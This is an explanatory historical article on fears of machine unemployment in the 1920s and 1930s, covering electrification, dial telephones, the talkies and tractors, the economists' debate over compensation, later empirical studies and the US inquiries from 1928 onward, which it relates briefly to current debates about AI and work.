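# How governments and movements responded to fears of machine unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s, and what this means for AI policy

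## The fear of machine unemployment between the wars

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when labour-saving methods spread faster than employers find new uses for labour. Between the First and Second World Wars, fear of it became a political issue in the industrial countries, especially the United States. The fear was much older, and nineteenth-century economists called it "the machinery question", but more people acted on it in the interwar years. Governments held inquiries and passed laws on working hours, some employers cut shifts, a movement led by engineers proposed to run the whole economy, and a few officials restricted machines. People debating artificial intelligence and work have since revived several of these ideas, including the shorter working week.

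*Inventing ourselves out of jobs?* (Bix, 2000) is the general history for the United States. It follows the debate from 1929 to 1981 through government, the unions, popular culture and business.

### New machines, and output per worker

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Between 1880 and 1930, as Devine recounts in *From Shafts to Wires*, manufacturers replaced the shafts and belts with electric motors on individual machines. This saved energy, but the larger gain was that managers could place machines where the work needed them instead of where the shaft ran, and so get more output from the same plant and workers. According to the horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of American factory power in 1899, 55 per cent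 in 1919 and 82 per cent in 1929. Between 1919 and 1929, power per production worker rose by nearly half.

The moving assembly line, which carries the product past workers who each repeat one task, spread at the same time. According to *The U.S. Economy in the 1920s*, the combination of the two kept productivity rising through the decade.

*Technical Changes in Manufacturing Industries* (Alford, 1929), written for a committee of the President's Conference on Unemployment, reported that output per factory worker rose by 4.7 per cent in total over the twenty years to 1919, then by 53.5 per cent over the next eight. Factories produced 46.5 per cent more goods in 1927 than in 1919 with 2.9 per cent fewer workers. Anyone who suspected that machines were replacing factory workers could find support in these figures, but they need some discounting. On Alford's own index, output per worker fell slightly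 between 1909 and 1919, so part of the later gain only made up for that fall, and the figures don't cover jobs in shops, offices and garages. Alford also reported that the average factory week was 48.7 hours in 1920 and 48.2 in 1926, so very little of the gain had gone into shorter hours.

Changes outside the factory were easier to see because they affected particular people in particular towns. Telephone operators, nearly all of them young women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers work the switching equipment themselves. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States, converted exchanges serving over half the national network to dial, one city at a time. Using census records, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that once a city had switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25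 working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and stayed down.

Sound film displaced workers even faster. About 20,000 musicians played in American cinemas in 1928, and within two years 9,885 of them had lost their jobs, by a government count quoted in *The Birth of the Talkies*. One pianist, who had averaged about $40 a week at a small theatre, had no job after October 1930 and lived on what his wife earned from occasional sewing. The musicians' union fought back in 1930 with an advertising campaign that cost over $500,000 and portrayed recorded music as a villainous robot, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*.

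*Displacement* is the loss of a particular job to a machine or new method, whether or not the worker finds another. *Compensation* covers the processes (lower prices, new spending, new investment) that may create jobs elsewhere to replace those lost to machines. The talkies produced some of both. Sound projection needed two licensed men in the booth, where one man and a boy had been enough before, and the union of stage employees and projectionists grew from about 24,000 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. But the new projectionists were not the theater musicians who had lost their jobs, so compensation can work for an industry, or a whole economy, without helping the people who were displaced.

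The number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 (Department of Agriculture figures reproduced by Southeast AgNet, 2026) to 1.3 million by 1939 (passages from Bix's book reprinted by Econlib). Farm employment fell from 12.2 million to 10.6 million between 1909 and 1939. Bix describes one cotton planter who bought tractors and cultivators and then got rid of 130 of the 160 sharecropping families (tenants who paid their rent in crops) on the land. The share of the national decline that can be attributed to tractors depends on how much labour each one saved. The most conservative estimate Bix cites is 150 hours per tractor per year. For 1.3 million tractors, that equals the work of roughly 100,000 full-time workers, a small part of the 1.6 million decline. Higher estimates would give a larger share.

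### Alarm in a boom

The fear of machine unemployment came before the Depression. *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (Lebergott, 1957) estimates that 11.9 per cent of the American labour force was out of work during a short slump in 1921. The following year Raymond Fosdick, later head of the Rockefeller Foundation, asked a graduating class whether education could "run fast enough" to keep up with machines. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on old fears of technology, gives this and several similar examples. The economy then recovered, and unemployment fell to 1.9 per cent by 1926.

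Unemployment had crept up again by February 1928, when the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands". The article reported that output was rising while employment fell, and gave labour-saving devices as an underlying cause. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* calls the claim overstated, since only 4.2 per cent of workers were unemployed at the time. Lebergott puts the rate for the year at 4.4 per cent. So the fear took hold when unemployment was at a level most governments would now consider good.

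Nobody at the time could have checked the fear of machine unemployment against a reliable national figure. In May 1929 a member of the British Parliament asked how unemployment compared in Britain, the United States, Germany and France, and was told that the United States compiled no official statistics (Hansard, 1929). Private estimates differed widely. Lebergott compares several, including two for 1926, published in the same 1929 volume, that put the number of unemployed at about 1.7 million and at zero.

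*What is Technological Unemployment?* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) traces the phrase "technological unemployment" to the economist Sumner Slichter, who used it in the *New Republic* on 8 February 1928. Slichter started from official data that showed fewer workers in factories and on the railways. He attributed the decline to the business cycle and technical progress, and he thought the business cycle was coming under control. Once the cycle no longer hid the effect of technical progress, he wrote, "the problem of 'technological' unemployment will be with us permanently." Twenty months later the stock market crashed, and it became clear that the cycle was not under control. John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who usually gets the credit for the phrase, published his essay on the subject in October 1930 and called the condition temporary.

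Küsters and Schneider searched Google's collection of digitised English-language books to see how widely the term "technological unemployment" was used. It came into frequent use during the 1920s and the Depression. The older phrase "machinery question" appears only rarely. "Labor displacement" later became nearly as common as "technological unemployment" but never overtook it. Books take time to write and print, so these trends probably lag behind the talk in newspapers and union halls.

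### Unemployment after 1929

In 1929 about 1.55 million Americans were out of work, 3.2 per cent of the labour force. By 1933 the number was 12.8 million, or 24.9 per cent. The rate fell to 14.3 per cent by 1937, then rose to 19.0 per cent in 1938 because of a new recession. These figures are also Lebergott's estimates and cover the whole civilian labour force, including farmers.

For a comparison between countries the available figures are narrower. Eichengreen and Hatton (1988), in *Interwar Unemployment in International Perspective*, bring together the standard series, which mostly describe wage earners in industry:

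| Unemployment in industry, per cent | 1929 | 1932 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (all non-farm work) | 5.3 | 36.3 | 27.9 |
| Britain | 10.4 | 22.1 | 12.9 |
| Germany | 13.3 | 43.8 | 3.2 |
| France | 1.0 | 15.4 | 7.8 |

Industry suffered most in the Depression, so these rates are well above those for the whole workforce. Eichengreen and Hatton note that the British average for the 1930s drops from 15.4 to 11.7 per cent when the base is the whole working population. The French row is the least reliable. Galenson and Zellner, who built the series in *International Comparison of Unemployment Rates* (1957), thought their French estimates too rough to print beside the others. The German series changes its source after 1932, and the figures around 1933 are uncertain because the Nazi government changed the administration of unemployment. Darby pointed out in *Three-and-a-Half Million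 U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* that the American figures for the later 1930s count people in government emergency jobs as unemployed. His correction lowers the national rate by 4 to 7 percentage points in the years from 1934 to 1941, but still leaves 1938 at 12 per cent or more.

The European rows for 1929 show that Britain and Germany had an unemployment problem before the crash. British industrial unemployment never fell below 9.7 per cent between 1921 and 1929, and the German rate reached 18 per cent in 1926. Europeans therefore argued about machines under harder conditions than Americans did. They often used the word *rationalisation*, which meant reorganising industry through mechanisation, standardisation and mergers.

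The usual explanation of the mass unemployment after 1929 is a collapse of *aggregate demand*, the total spending in an economy. When households and firms stop buying, employers dismiss workers regardless of what equipment they own. Economists at the time disagreed about how much of the unemployment machines had caused, but the timing alone makes it hard to blame machines for most of it. Motors, tractors and dial telephones spread over decades, while American unemployment rose almost eightfold in four years.

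People out of work, however, could see machines but not aggregate demand. Bix describes the anger in one town when a contractor on a public road used machines worth $75,000 and needed only eight men, while a similar site nearby employed forty men with shovels. In 1931 Albert Einstein blamed the distress of the time on man-made machines. The idea that machines caused unemployment had looked overstated in 1928, but it now seemed to explain what people saw around them.

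The fear faded as war approached. By 1940, according to Bix, Americans had begun to see labour-saving machinery as a strength in a dangerous world. Unemployment was still 14.6 per cent that year by Lebergott's count, but had fallen to 1.2 per cent in 1944.

### What people did about it

Küsters and Schneider show that economists have never agreed on what "technological unemployment" means. Some apply the term to individuals whose skills a machine has made redundant, others only to a rise in the overall unemployment rate, and few say how long the joblessness must last. A telephone operator who loses her job and becomes a typist six months later counts as evidence of technological unemployment under one definition and as evidence against it under another. Many interwar disputes were likewise about definitions.

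The most popular remedy was *work-sharing*, which means cutting hours per worker so that the same work employs more people. Who bears the cost depends on whether hourly or weekly pay stays fixed. A factory with 100 workers on a 48-hour week uses 4,800 hours of labour, so at 40 hours a week it needs 120 workers for the same output. If hourly pay stays the same, the wage bill does not change, and the original 100 workers fund the 20 new jobs by each taking home a sixth less. If weekly pay stays the same, the wage bill rises by a fifth, and the employer must absorb the increase, raise prices, or find a way to need fewer than 120 workers, such as buying more machines.

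The main responses were these:

- Official inquiries in the United States, from 1928 to 1941.
- Voluntary work-sharing by employers, such as the six-hour day at the cereal maker Kellogg's and the national Share-the-Work drive.
- The technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to take over the running of the economy.
- American rules on hours: the thirty-hour bill, the "Blue Eagle" agreement of July 1933, in which employers pledged to limit hours and pay minimum wages, and the later forty-hour week.
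- Limits and outright bans on machines in the United States and Germany, including caps on how many hours a week a factory could run its machinery.
- Pensions, unemployment insurance and severance pay, the last of which people then called a "dismissal wage".
- The French forty-hour week of 1936.

All of these measures rested on a diagnosis of why people had lost their jobs, so the first question is whether machines had replaced them or customers had stopped buying. The other questions are whether each measure did what its backers promised, who paid for it (employers, customers, taxpayers or the workers who still had jobs), and how long it lasted after the emergency had passed.

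## Did machines destroy jobs? The economists' dispute and later evidence

Before the crash, economists had argued for more than a century about whether machines cause unemployment. Most of the argument was about compensation, meaning whether new jobs in other industries replace the ones a machine destroys. An example with made-up numbers shows how they could, and where the process could break down.

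### Compensation step by step

Suppose 1,000 workers make 1,000 units of a good that sells for $10 a unit. Buyers spend $10,000, all of which goes to wages, so each worker earns $10. Then the industry adopts a machine that halves the labour needed for each unit. The machine costs almost nothing, and competition between producers pushes the price down to $5.

If buyers still wanted only 1,000 units, 500 workers could make them and the other 500 would lose their jobs. But people usually buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Economists measure how much more with the *price elasticity of demand*. If the elasticity is a constant, e, then the number of units sold at a price P is

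1,000 × (10 / P)^e

so halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise to about 1,414 units. Each unit now takes half a worker, so about 707 workers keep their jobs and 293 lose them.

Buyers now spend 1,414 × $5, or about $7,071, on a good that used to cost them $10,000. They have $2,929 left over. If they spend it on other things, and each $10 of spending employs one person there, they create about 293 jobs, as many as the machine destroyed. If they hoard the money, the 293 workers stay unemployed.

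| Price elasticity | Units sold | Jobs in the industry | Spending on the good | Jobs elsewhere if total spending is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 707 | $7,071 | +293 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | $20,000 | −1,000 |

With an elasticity of 1, sales double and the industry still needs all its workers. With an elasticity of 2, it hires another 1,000, but buyers must spend an extra $10,000 on its goods. If they take that money from their other purchases, other industries lose 1,000 jobs. The number of jobs therefore depends on total spending, and the elasticity affects only which industries they are in.

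The good outcome depends on several assumptions, the first being that the price falls. A single seller with no competitors could keep charging $10, sell the same 1,000 units with 500 workers, and take $5,000 in profit. Whether the other 500 find work then depends on what the owner does with the profit.

The $2,929 that buyers save is exactly what the 293 dismissed workers used to earn. If those workers stop shopping as soon as their wages stop, shops lose as much trade from them as they gain from everyone else, and no new jobs appear. Until new jobs do appear, other money has to replace the lost wages, such as the workers' savings, relief payments, or borrowing by firms that want to expand. The workers also have to be able to do the new jobs, which may be in another town or need other skills.

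Employment grew in some industries that adopted new machines and fell in others. The president of the United Auto Workers, R. J. Thomas, reported that output per worker in the car industry rose by 134 per cent between 1923 and 1939, while production rose by 212 per cent and employment by 30 per cent. Cheaper cars were only part of the reason, since incomes and roads had also improved. The passages from Bix's history on Econlib also describe the cigar industry, where large companies adopted rolling machines just as people were smoking fewer cigars. At least 56,000 cigar-making jobs disappeared between 1921 and 1935.

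### The argument that workers would find new jobs

In 1803 the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that machines throw people out of work but also lower prices, which raises consumption until it employs more people than before. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time, at first agreed, but in 1821 he wrote that machinery could do workers real harm. He still opposed any attempt to discourage it because, as Küsters and Schneider explain, he expected capital to move abroad if one country held machines back, which would leave that country's workers worse off. Karl Marx thought that capitalism both produced a "reserve army" of unemployed workers and depended on it.

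By the late 1920s most American economists sided with Say. Paul Douglas, an economist at the University of Chicago and later a US senator, restated the case in a 1930 article on technological unemployment for the *American Federationist*, the magazine of the main union federation. He developed it the next year in *The Problem of Unemployment*, written with Aaron Director. As in the worked example, a lower price either sells enough extra goods to keep the workers busy or leaves buyers with money to spend on other things, which employs the workers elsewhere. If the employer keeps the gain instead of cutting the price, spending or investing it also creates jobs, so on this view permanent technological unemployment cannot happen.

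Douglas and Director did accept that machines could cause temporary unemployment. Competition may take time to force prices down, buyers to redirect their spending, and workers to move between industries. None of these delays looked serious in 1928, when about one worker in twenty-three was unemployed, but they mattered far more a few years later.

*Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress* (Dankert, 1933) defended the optimistic view at the bottom of the Depression. Dankert, who taught economics at Dartmouth College, was answering claims like one in *Harper's* magazine in 1931 that there was "no longer enough work to go around." If machines had used up the world's supply of work, Dankert asked, why had people only just noticed, after more than a century of rapid mechanical change? Dankert also argued that a permanent shortage of jobs was out of the question because human wants had no visible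 limit.

Dankert attributed the slump to prices falling quickly while wages, rents and interest fell slowly. An employer who has to pay workers more than their output now sells for will dismiss some of them. Dankert didn't want employers to slash wages indiscriminately, but he thought depressions would be shorter and milder if wages and other slow-moving prices adjusted faster. Douglas's argument relied on buyers spending what they saved, while Dankert's relied on wages and prices adjusting until employers found it worth hiring again.

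### Keynes's "temporary phase of maladjustment"

Keynes's "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" is the most famous text in the dispute, and readers often misremember what it claims. According to Küsters and Schneider, Keynes tried out the ideas in 1928 before audiences at Winchester College and in Cambridge, gave them as a lecture in Madrid in the summer of 1930, and published them that October. He therefore began work on it before the 1929 crash, when unemployment in Britain had already been high for most of the decade.

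Keynes defined technological unemployment as labour-saving that outruns the search for new uses for labour, and he believed Britain was suffering from it at the time. But he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment" caused by rapid economic change, and he took the speed of that change as a sign that humanity was on its way to solving its economic problem. He also blamed the world's banks for keeping interest rates too high, an explanation based on spending and investment rather than machines.

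The fifteen-hour week comes from a separate part of the essay, about the year 2030. Keynes expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher by then, so people would have what they needed and little work would be left. Because most people would still want some work to feel content, he proposed spreading what remained as thinly as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. This was a prediction about leisure in a rich society, not a remedy for the unemployment of 1930. Küsters and Schneider find that many later writers who invoke him confuse the two.

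Living standards have risen much as Keynes expected, but working hours have fallen far less than he predicted. A distinction in his essay may explain why. Keynes separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel because they want to be ahead of others. He conceded that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable". If they are, people will keep buying more as they grow richer, which makes a fifteen-hour week less likely but helps compensation, because new uses for labour won't run out.

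In his *General Theory* of 1936, Keynes attributed mass unemployment to a lack of aggregate demand, and machines play very little part in his explanation.

### Doubts about compensation

In 1931 Alvin Hansen, an American economist who later became a leading interpreter of Keynes, published a paper on what he called institutional frictions. In the textbook account, wages and prices adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. Hansen pointed to obstacles to this adjustment, such as union wage scales and firms with enough market power to hold their prices. While these remain, a displaced worker may stay unemployed. Because new machines keep arriving, a country could always have some people in this position, even if each of them found work eventually.

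By 1938 Hansen's worry had changed. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) describes his fear in *Full Recovery or Stagnation?* that growth was over because population growth and technological innovation were both exhausted. The reasoning is that firms invest to serve more people or to exploit new inventions, and that investment is a large part of the spending that keeps people employed. On this view, the economy of the 1930s had too little new technology. Within seven years, Hansen had argued that new technology could leave workers stranded and that a lack of it could too. The two positions are compatible because a new machine saves labour but also gives firms a reason to invest.

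Emil Lederer was a German economist who had fled the Nazis and settled in New York. In a 1938 study for the International Labour Office, the League of Nations' labour agency in Geneva, he dropped the assumption that machines cost nothing. He distinguished inventions that create new products, which need new factories and workers, from improvements that make existing products with less labour. These improvements also need capital, and if the leading firms draw it away from the rest of the economy, other industries can't expand enough to hire the workers those firms have dismissed. Lederer therefore thought labour-saving change was dangerous when it outpaced the supply of capital for expansion.

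Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an essay called "The Bogey of Technological Unemployment" in December 1938. He argued that technological unemployment was a myth for industry as a whole, because technology had created new industries and widened the market for old ones by making goods cheaper. He accepted that it could be a very serious problem for a town whose mill had shut or a craft that a new method had replaced. He offered little proof for the general claim, in a year when unemployment was 19 per cent. But he distinguished the effect on the economy from the effect on particular workers, which many people on both sides had failed to do, and that distinction has held up well.

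Hans Neisser, another German émigré, gave the most careful statement in the *American Economic Review* in 1942. He called the theory of technological unemployment "a stepchild of economic science", since most American textbooks avoided it. Neisser rejected the argument of Douglas and Director. He thought the theory of wage and price adjustment was sounder, but only because its conclusion was weaker. It describes a final state in which firms have changed their size and equipment, and wages, prices and interest rates have settled. It doesn't show that a real economy reaches that state, or how long it would take. Neisser compared the process to a race between machines that displace labour and investment that re-employs it, and held that theory alone could not predict which would win.

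Neisser nevertheless thought the public vastly exaggerated how much unemployment machines had caused. He believed they had caused relatively little in the past, partly because other forces had been raising employment at the same time. He also warned both sides against arguing from the raw unemployment figures, because finding the effect of machines would require holding the other causes constant.

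### How opinion shifted

Gregory Woirol's 1996 history of the technological unemployment debates divides the period by what most economists believed. Between 1927 and 1929, they accepted the purchasing-power argument of Say and Douglas. From 1933 to 1940, they argued instead that displaced workers would find jobs if wages and prices could adjust, so lasting unemployment was evidence that something was preventing that adjustment. In the middle and late 1940s, influenced by Keynes, they agreed with Neisser that nothing in the economy guarantees displaced workers new jobs.

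The third position sounds the gloomiest, but it ended the dispute. The war had brought full employment, and economists now thought that governments could maintain it by managing total spending. If a government can always add enough demand, it matters much less whether the economy would recover on its own. By the early 1950s, according to Woirol, economists were about as confident as they had been in the late 1920s.

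Economists never settled the theoretical question. Küsters and Schneider read all 153 articles that mention technological unemployment in twelve leading economics journals and found a surprising degree of agreement that new technology may cause unemployment. The 43 recent textbooks they examined leave the subject out when they discuss technology and jobs.

### Productivity in the 1930s

Economists of the time had no good way to follow Neisser's advice and separate the effect of machines on jobs from other influences. Researchers have since tried to do so using company archives, census forms and national accounts.

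Labour-saving change may have been unusually fast during the Depression, a period commonly pictured as one of idle factories and cancelled investment. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), Alexander Field proposed that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. He measured this by total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contribution of extra labour and capital. In an interview excerpted in *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s* (2011), he said that the American economy produced almost 40 per cent more in 1941 than in 1929, with virtually no more hours of labour or private capital.

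If that figure is right and output per hour rose by 40 per cent, firms in 1941 could have made everything they made in 1929 with about 71 per cent of the hours. Total hours of work would have fallen unless the country bought 40 per cent more goods and services. So the fear that machines were getting ahead of demand was not foolish.

But productivity was speeding up outside the factories that most people feared. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) attributes 83 per cent of productivity growth in the private non-farm economy between 1919 and 1929 to manufacturing, but only 48 per cent in the Depression years, when manufacturing's own productivity grew half as fast. Transport, public utilities and distribution made up the difference. Trucks and paved roads also saved labour, but they caused much less alarm than assembly lines.

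Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) dispute Field's ranking in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*. They built new estimates for 38 industries, with better coverage of services and a finer measure of labour quality. They found slower productivity growth than earlier estimates had, and they reject the claim that the 1930s had the fastest growth of the century. Part of the disagreement is about how much of the growth between 1929 and 1941 came from better-educated workers rather than new methods. Field (2026) has since restated his case in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*. Even if Bakker and his colleagues are right about the ranking, productivity still grew during the slump.

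### What happened to the telephone operators

A national total can't show what happened to the people whom machines replaced. The best evidence on them comes from the switch to dial telephones, because each city switched on a known date and the new equipment did one specific job. Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the switch in hundreds of places. Most of their analysis covers 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They examine what happened to the women who were operators when their city switched, and to the young women who came after them.

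To answer the first, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individual women from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. Using family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online, they traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared each operator with working women of a similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and compared cities that had switched with cities that had not. They could trace only about one operator in six, so they gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace.

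Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later. The difference was not larger because most operators left the job within a decade anyway. Operators over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, were hurt most. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, roughly one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch. Few operators found other work with the telephone company or as switchboard operators elsewhere, and some moved away.

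In a survey from the time, the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor questioned 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18, another 33 had found work in shops, offices, factories and other places, and 27 had neither been rehired nor found other work. Many of those who had found work had first spent time unemployed, and then earned less than before.

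The young women who came after them did much better. The switch removed close to 2 per cent of the jobs held by white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of this group who were working. Compared with similar cities, the share of working young women who were operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5, with beauty parlour and office machine jobs making up most of the remaining difference. Women in their early twenties tended to move into office jobs that paid about the same, while those under 21 were more likely to end up waiting on tables for lower pay.

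This looks like compensation, but not of the kind that Say and Douglas described. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch, citing the cost of the new equipment, so callers had no savings to spend elsewhere. Dialling also saved businesses less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Instead, other employers hired young women who would once have become telephone operators. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers may have wanted stenographers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for staff.

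The estimated effect on young women's employment is close to zero but not very precise. Feigenbaum and Gross can only just rule out, at the 10 per cent level, that employment fell by one for every job lost. Their wage data are thin, and they can't exclude a wage change of 10 per cent in either direction. In the cities where the Depression hit hardest, employers who had no customers did not create new jobs for displaced operators, and young women's employment fell after the switch to dial. The fall was larger where the slump was worse.

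### Cheap electricity in a slump

Electric motors were used much more widely than telephone exchanges, which were a small part of the economy. The motors' effect on jobs is hard to measure because thriving places buy more motors and hire more people. Morin (2016), in *The labour market consequences of technology adoption*, found a way around this problem in the concrete industry.

American power stations ran mainly on falling water or coal. Hydroelectric plants already captured about 90 per cent of the energy in the water, so their power was cheap from the start and had little room to become cheaper. Coal plants captured only about 25 per cent of the energy in coal, and engineers kept improving them. States that relied on coal therefore began with more expensive electricity and saw its price fall faster, for reasons unrelated to demand for concrete. Concrete is a useful industry to study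 because its plants can't move to wherever power is cheapest. Concrete is heavy and ready-mixed concrete sets within hours, so plants have to be near their customers.

Morin assembled records for 630 concrete plants open in both 1929 and 1935 from the original census forms for those years. A typical plant had 13 workers. Where electricity became cheaper, plants installed more electric horsepower per worker and got more output from each worker. They employed fewer people and didn't sell detectably more concrete. Cheaper electricity explains about 15 per cent of the industry's fall in employment. The effect was larger in counties where the Depression was deeper.

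In the worked example's terms, the elasticity of demand was close to zero. Producers cut their prices, but a builder with no projects doesn't buy concrete just because it is cheaper. Morin also suggests that plants used the slump to reorganise, since they lost little output by stopping work to install new equipment when they had few orders.

The other 85 per cent of the job losses had other causes, and the census forms suggest that the main one was plants closing or shrinking. Morin scanned about 2,500 forms for 1929 and 1,100 for 1935. The census covered only plants with sales above $5,000 a year, so more than half of the industry had closed or shrunk below that line.

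Morin's design measures displacement in one industry, so it can't detect jobs that cheaper concrete may have created elsewhere. Morin leaves open whether the result holds for the whole economy. Other studies suggest that the effect on jobs depends on the industry. According to *Powering Up Productivity*, electrification in American manufacturing raised output per worker quickly and for a long time. Output and employment both grew where firms were small to begin with, but productivity rose without adding jobs where firms were large. One explanation is that large firms face less competition and can keep the gains as profit instead of lowering prices.

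Household appliances displaced workers too. Haustein (2025) found that the spread of electric refrigerators made men who sold ice for kitchen iceboxes about 11 percentage points more likely to leave the trade. Leaving a trade does not necessarily mean becoming unemployed, and the same caution applies to the concrete workers and the operators.

Sometimes workers left first, and their departure led farmers to mechanise. After the great Mississippi flood of 1927, large numbers of people moved out of the flooded counties. Farmers there then mechanised faster than farmers in similar counties nearby, according to research by Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu that Morin describes. Anyone looking only at the number of tractors and the loss of farmhands would have wrongly concluded that the tractors had displaced the workers.

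### How much of the unemployment came from machines?

Meredith Givens, an economist of the time, estimated that mechanisation might account for 10 to 15 per cent of joblessness at most. He attributed the rest to "idle machines rather than the busy machines", in a passage that Econlib reprints from Bix. Applied to 1933, when 12.8 million Americans were out of work, his estimate gives at most 1.3 to 1.9 million people, roughly as many as were unemployed for any reason in 1929. Mechanisation could therefore have caused a lot of unemployment by the standards of a normal year and still have accounted for a small part of it during the Depression.

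Morin's figure of 15 per cent for the concrete industry agrees with Givens's partly by coincidence, since Morin's is a share of lost jobs in one industry and Givens's is a share of unemployment in the whole country. But machines were likely to do harm in concrete, because demand for it had collapsed. If they explain only about a seventh of the losses there, they are unlikely to explain most of the losses in the country.

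The recovery complicates this, because by 1937 American output was back to about its 1929 level, yet 14.3 per cent of the labour force was unemployed, against 3.2 per cent in 1929. Even with Darby's correction for people in government emergency jobs, the rate was several points higher than before the crash. Spending had recovered to its 1929 level, but the labour force had grown by about a tenth and each worker produced more. On these figures, someone could fairly claim that rising productivity was keeping millions out of work.

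The same gap also fits the demand explanation. An economy that can produce more each year needs spending to grow each year, and spending had not grown between 1929 and 1937. When the war raised demand, unemployment fell to 1.2 per cent in 1944, even though the motors, tractors and dial exchanges were still in place. Military service accounts for part of that fall, since more than eleven million people were in the armed forces. But factories and farms had to replace those people, and they hired almost everyone who was left, so the machines had not made the unemployed useless to employers who had orders to fill.

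Job losses can't be divided by percentage between machines and the Depression, because the two interacted. Dial telephones did not measurably reduce young women's employment in most cities, but they did in the cities with the worst slumps. Cheap electricity eliminated more jobs where the Depression was deeper. An operator who lost her job in a badly hit town in 1932 was out of work both because of the new exchange and because no one else was hiring. If only one of these had happened, she might have had a job.

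The evidence suggests that different groups needed different remedies. Most of the unemployed of 1933 needed customers to start buying again, which limits on machines would not have achieved. Operators over 25 were less likely to be working ten years after the exchange switched, and they needed direct help as well as a general recovery, such as severance pay, a pension or training for another job. When the alarm began in 1928, little was known about such workers. Isador Lubin's survey of more than 700 recently dismissed workers in three cities was one of the first attempts to find out how people fared after losing their jobs.

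## Official inquiries in the United States, 1928 to 1941

When Lubin carried out his survey, he was also advising the Senate on the first of several federal inquiries into unemployment. Over the next thirteen years, a committee of business and union leaders, the government's relief agency, a planning committee and a joint investigation by Congress and the executive branch each examined how machines were affecting jobs. They had little earlier data to build on. According to *Report on Employment Statistics*, federal employment figures in 1920 covered only factories and railways and did not count the unemployed.

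### The Senate hearings and Lubin's survey

In May 1928 the Senate instructed its Committee on Education and Labor to investigate the causes of unemployment. James Couzens, a Michigan Republican who had made a fortune as Henry Ford's business partner, chaired the hearings, which ran from December 1928 to February 1929.

In the summer of 1927 the American Federation of Labor kept hearing of unemployment around the country, so it began collecting monthly returns from local unions in 24 industrial centres. *Unemployment in the United States*, a volume of evidence to Congress, describes the results. In June 1929, when industrial output reached a record, 9 per cent of union members were out of work, and the Federation attributed part of this to mechanisation. Lebergott's estimate for the whole labour force that year is 3.2 per cent. The Federation's figure is a poor guide to national unemployment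 because many union members worked in building and other trades where jobs were irregular even in good years, but it suggests that a fair number of skilled workers were idle at the peak of the boom.

In *The absorption of the unemployed by American industry*, a pamphlet for the Brookings Institution, Lubin (1929) studied what happened to workers after they lost their jobs, rather than how many people were jobless. Close to half of the more than 700 workers, all of whom had recently lost a job, still had no steady work when interviewed. Many of the others had spent months looking, and a good number had taken a pay cut.

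These results came from a prosperous year, and they did not fit well with the view that displaced workers moved quickly into other industries. But the sample was small and came from only three cities, and some workers had lost their jobs too recently to have had much chance of finding another. Unlike Feigenbaum and Gross in their later study of the telephone operators, Lubin had no comparison group, so he could not separate the harm done by dismissal from the ordinary difficulty of finding work.

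The Federation cited Lubin's study to support its programme for displaced workers, which called for shorter hours, higher incomes, federal employment offices and vocational guidance for people whose crafts had disappeared. Couzens's committee accepted much less when it reported in February 1929. It wanted employers to steady their hiring and to run any unemployment insurance themselves. It asked government for better employment offices, public works planned in advance for use in slumps, and a count of the unemployed in the 1930 census.

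Most of that modest list eventually became law. The census included the count, and Senator Robert Wagner of New York turned the other ideas into bills. President Hoover signed one on monthly employment statistics in 1930 and one on planning public works in 1931. He vetoed the bill on employment offices, which Congress passed again under Roosevelt in 1933. None of these laws dealt specifically with machines, though employment offices are useful to workers who lose their jobs for any reason.

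### The 1929 report on recent economic changes

The Committee on Recent Economic Changes (1929), which Hoover chaired until he became president, published the most confident of the official reports a few months before the stock market crashed. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research body, was responsible for the facts, including Alford's figures on factory output, and the committee was responsible for interpreting them.

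The committee thought rising pay helped explain why machines had not caused mass unemployment. The purchasing power of wages had risen by 0.5 per cent a year between 1896 and 1913, but it rose by 2.1 per cent a year between 1922 and 1927 because wages went up while prices stayed level. After paying for food, clothing and shelter, families therefore had money left for what the committee called "optional consumption". They spent much of it on travel, entertainment, education, insurance, hotels and restaurants, and these "mass services" hired millions of people whom farms, mines and factories no longer needed. The committee believed that this growth in services had saved the country from a critical unemployment problem.

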